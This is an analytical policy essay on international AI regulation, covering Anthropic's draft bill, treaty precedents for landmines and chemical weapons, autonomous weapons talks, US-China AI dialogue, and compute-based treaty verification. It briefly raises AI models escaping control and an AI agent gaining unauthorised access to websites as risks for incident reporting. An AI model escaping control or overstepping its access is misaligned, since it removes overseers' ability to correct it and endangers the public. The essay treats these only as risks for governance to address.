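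Anthropic surprised campaigners with a draft bill it had circulated in Congress, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would have required outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could have asked a court to block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The disaster had to threaten to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or to cost $1 billion. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Calvin said the bill could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

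On Bloomfield's spectrum, Anthropic was a competitor entrepreneur if it thought a modest federal law was the most Congress would pass, and a creative resister if it mainly wanted to replace stricter state rules. The draft fits either motive. The revised text will be better evidence of which motive it had, especially if Anthropic accepts Trahan's proposal to let stricter state laws stand.

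## Could AI follow the path of the landmine or chemical weapons treaty?

One senator can hold up an AI bill and one state can block a decision in the CCW, but earlier campaigns got past such obstacles in two ways. For landmines and cluster munitions, willing states moved negotiations out of a forum that required consensus, wrote strong treaties among themselves and relied on stigma to influence the countries that didn't join. For chemical weapons, the countries that held most of the weapons agreed on a ban with inspections, and the industry that could make the weapons helped design it.

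The landmine treaty's approach depends heavily on visible harm, because the treaty influences countries that never sign it mainly through public disgust. The approach also needs a few governments willing to host and lead the talks. Finally, the treaty has to be worth having even if the major powers stay out, as the landmine treaty is because a country that clears its minefields makes its own farmers safer even if Russia never joins.

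Following the path of the chemical weapons treaty would require the main holders to want a ban and the industry to accept inspectors. Companies consent more easily when they have something else to sell. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to develop substitutes. On either treaty's path, negotiators must be able to define what they are banning, and those who give it up must be able to manage without it.

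| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Ban on training superintelligence | Narrow red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Some, but the machine's role is often unclear | None yet | Break-ins for hacking; none for nuclear launch |
| Definable object | A function, not a type of weapon | Disputed; computing power is a rough substitute | Clear for nuclear launch, less so for hacking |
| Limited usefulness or a substitute | No, and armies rely on them more each year | Specialised AI replaces only part of the expected gain | Yes, for most |
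| Sponsoring states | Austria and others, but no host for separate talks | None for a treaty | Britain might be one |
| Industry consent | Unlikely from drone makers | Several companies are trying to build it | Plausible |
| Value without the major powers | Some | Very little | Little for nuclear launch, more for rules on sales |

### Why autonomous weapons differ from landmines

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. They thought it had recruited allies and educated diplomats much as its predecessors did. But it had also borrowed the argument that worked against mines, that the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians. A mine will never be able to do this, but engineers can improve a drone's software. They expected that autonomous weapons might one day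 comply with the laws of war at least as well as remotely operated ones.

Rosert and Sauer also doubted that autonomous weapons form a category. An army can add autonomy to almost any weapon, use it for part of a mission and switch it off again. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one, and it leaves no characteristic wound, whereas mines tore off feet and lasers would have blinded people. People will also have trouble stigmatising a weapon if they disagree about whether it exists. Rosert and Sauer counted the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it finds a target, as already fully autonomous, but experts quoted in November 2026 saw no evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

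Rosert and Sauer recommended replacing the argument about civilians with the argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. The Holy See later made the same case in Geneva. The dignity argument is more durable, but it lacks the landmine campaign's great advantage, which was that surgeons could show governments the evidence.

They also suggested requiring human control over the use of force instead of banning a class of weapons. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* considers such a requirement feasible but difficult to agree on within the CCW. Negotiators moved toward one in the experts' text of September 2026. But compliance would be hard to check. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

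### Whether to leave the CCW

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each gave up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after one failed attempt. The campaign against autonomous weapons has stayed through three of the convention's review conferences, the first two in 2016 and 2021.

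| Subject | Starting point | Treaty | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Campaign founded, October 1992 | December 1997 | 5 |
| Cluster munitions | Coalition founded, November 2003 | December 2008 | 5 |
| Blinding lasers | Sweden and Switzerland seek a ban, 1986 | October 1995 | 9 |
| Nuclear weapons | Campaign founded, 2007 | July 2017 | 10 |
| Chemical weapons | Hague declaration, 1899 | January 1993 | 93 |
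| Autonomous weapons | Campaign launched, April 2013 | None | 13 so far |
| Superintelligence | Call for a prohibition, October 2025 | None | 1 so far |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, since no single campaign against gas lasted 93 years. But the campaign against autonomous weapons has already taken more than twice as long as the two campaigns that moved outside the CCW, and the experts' new mandate runs until 2028.

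Human Rights Watch proposed an independent process after the failure of 2021, but just before the 2026 conference it and its partners were still asking for a CCW protocol. Since then, some observers have called for talks elsewhere. The Red Cross told governments to "find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That wording does not limit governments to the CCW.

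In 2020, Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave the CCW. Only 30 of its members supported a ban, and no state had taken the lead as Canada and Norway once did. Support looks much stronger now. At least 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules in November 2026. Norway began the cluster munitions process with less support. Only 25 states had backed a Swedish declaration at the CCW in 2006, and 46 committed themselves in Oslo three months later.

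The campaign still lacks a government prepared to invite others to sign a treaty by a fixed date, as Lloyd Axworthy did for landmines. Austria is the obvious candidate, but the two-year mandate gives it and its more cautious allies a reason to wait.

Rosert and Sauer preferred to reform the CCW and proposed lobbying for majority votes, since consensus there is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require. Russia would presumably resist losing its veto. Even if it lost a vote, it could carry on as before, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. But a vote would at least produce a text while keeping the negotiations in the UN.

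Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also go to the UN General Assembly, though they would first have to turn the experts' text into a treaty. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exporting conventional weapons, took this route after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013. The Assembly adopted the treaty within a week by 154 votes to 3.

A treaty without the major powers would still have some value. Members could stop exporting autonomous weapons and their parts, and agree on how their own soldiers keep control. But mines were of modest use to most armies that gave them up, while drones now do much of the killing in Ukraine. Five countries near Russia have decided they need mines. They would probably be even less willing to give up autonomous drones if Russia kept its own.

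### What a third of the world's states can do

Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm might begin to spread rapidly once a third of states supported it, which is about 64 of the UN's 193 members. Austria's 2026 resolution received 163 votes in favour, but the United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, and China abstained. These four countries account for about 55 per cent of the world's military spending, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for 2024.

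The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a better test of the threshold than a vote to begin talks. In 2017, 122 states adopted it, and about half the world's states have since signed or joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or joined, or given up its weapons as a result of the treaty. Stigma did influence some investors. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, partly because of the treaty.

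The landmine treaty had more influence on countries that never joined, and Rosert and Sauer cite research on its "social power" over them. Mines were also easier to give up than nuclear weapons. A large majority of states can probably change the behaviour of a country that doesn't much need a weapon, but not of one that thinks its survival depends on it. Governments that expect superintelligence to determine who leads the world will be closer to the nuclear case.

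### A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China

A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would bind hardly any of the leading developers. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, five are American (counting Google DeepMind by its parent company), three are Chinese, and the lowest-scoring, Mistral, is French. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent.

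A treaty on superintelligence may need wider participation than the landmine treaty to work. Each country that gives up landmines removes some of the harm, even if others keep theirs. But if superintelligence would escape control, as campaigners fear, 192 countries could refrain from building it and be no safer once a company in the 193rd succeeded. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant.

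Supporters of such a treaty can reply that a coalition including the Netherlands and Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A coalition would likewise have to control rented computing as well as sales. Its hold over China would also weaken with time. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind.

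Treaty members could also close their markets, but this would do little to deter a company that expects its next system to be worth more than all its current sales. Stigma might have more effect on the staff. Frontier developers depend on a few thousand researchers, many of whom could work elsewhere, and a treaty that made superintelligence disreputable might persuade some of them to leave. This is uncertain, though, because most of Google's staff stayed during the dispute over Project Maven.

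Great powers sometimes join treaties they initially stayed out of. China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty and joined in 2020. France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. But that treaty let both countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had.

The main problem with relying on states to join later is that it could take too long. If a campaign against superintelligence that began in October 2025 moved as fast as the one against landmines, states would sign a treaty around the end of 2030. The last critical state would join around 2037 if it took as long as China took to join the Arms Trade Treaty, or around 2054 if it took 24 years. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its 2024 survey,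 released in September 2026, gave 2042. Many campaigners expect machines to reach that point much sooner. Still, a treaty among willing states could give the superpowers a tested text and trained inspectors to use if an accident changed their minds.

### The United States and China

A ban modeled on the chemical weapons treaty would have to start with the US and China, which have so far agreed mainly to talk. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

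*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the deal, which match closely except that the Chinese text uses the term AI for the technology. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Before leaving for China in November, Bessent said the talks were also meant to share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

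Even an alert channel will take some work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to handle them. He suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country as one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach might not have met Chan's standard.

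Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

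Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks out a single soldier, while "no major military operation" would exclude almost every autonomous weapon. The narrower version fits American policy better, since the United States was resisting binding rules in Geneva that same week. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons but is a weaker commitment.

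Leaders who trusted each other more might have used the summit to begin arms control. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. China is close enough to the lead in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to stop.

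The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they negotiated over chemical weapons. In 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their stocks and let each other inspect some sites, and a year later they agreed to destroy most of those stocks. The equivalent for AI would be for the United States and China to exchange figures on large data centres and the chips in them, then allow trial visits, but neither government has proposed this. By 1989 the superpowers also had far more chemical weapons than they needed, whereas American and Chinese companies are still buying all the computing power they can get.

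### What inspectors would have to establish

Promises are simplest to verify when each side would keep them anyway. Neither China nor the United States wants a software error to launch its missiles, so a pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons has some value even though neither would let foreign inspectors examine its command system.

A limit on AI training offers a much greater reward for cheating than a ban on landmines or chemical weapons. Outsiders could more easily monitor a ban that covered only the use of superintelligence. But Sterri and Skjelbred warn that if research continued under such a ban, investors could fund ever more capable systems while they waited for the ban to weaken, and then release them all at once. To avoid this, a treaty would have to restrict training too, and inspectors would need to show that nobody was hiding a large cluster of chips or using a declared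 one for forbidden training.

MIRI's draft treaty, with its limit of 10²⁴ operations and its monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100 chips, gives a sense of the scale. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. The time that 16 chips would need to reach the limit is therefore

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

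A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days. It would draw perhaps 1.4 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary factories. But the same cluster would need about 19 months to match the training of GPT-4. Inspectors who could find only the largest sites would still delay a cheater considerably, though the delay would shrink as chips got faster and developers learned to do more with less computing.

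Because small clusters are easy to hide, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed combining this tracking with records of what the chips do. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, the developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against the logs. The managed access that chemical companies accepted similarly aims to show inspectors what a plant is making without revealing how. Nobody has tried Shavit's scheme between rival states, and chip factories in China as well as Taiwan would have to take part.

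Red lines against spreading dangerous AI abilities may fit the model of the chemical weapons treaty better. The great powers turned against gas partly because it had become a cheap weapon for weaker states. The UN human rights office now warns that autonomous weapons could reach armed groups and criminals, and the United States and China both have reason to fear someone using AI to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. They might agree that no company should release a model that tests show can do either.

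A rule limiting the release of AI models for download would restrict China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. China could object that the United States was asking it to give up an advantage while keeping a more powerful one, as several Middle Eastern governments did when asked to give up chemical weapons.
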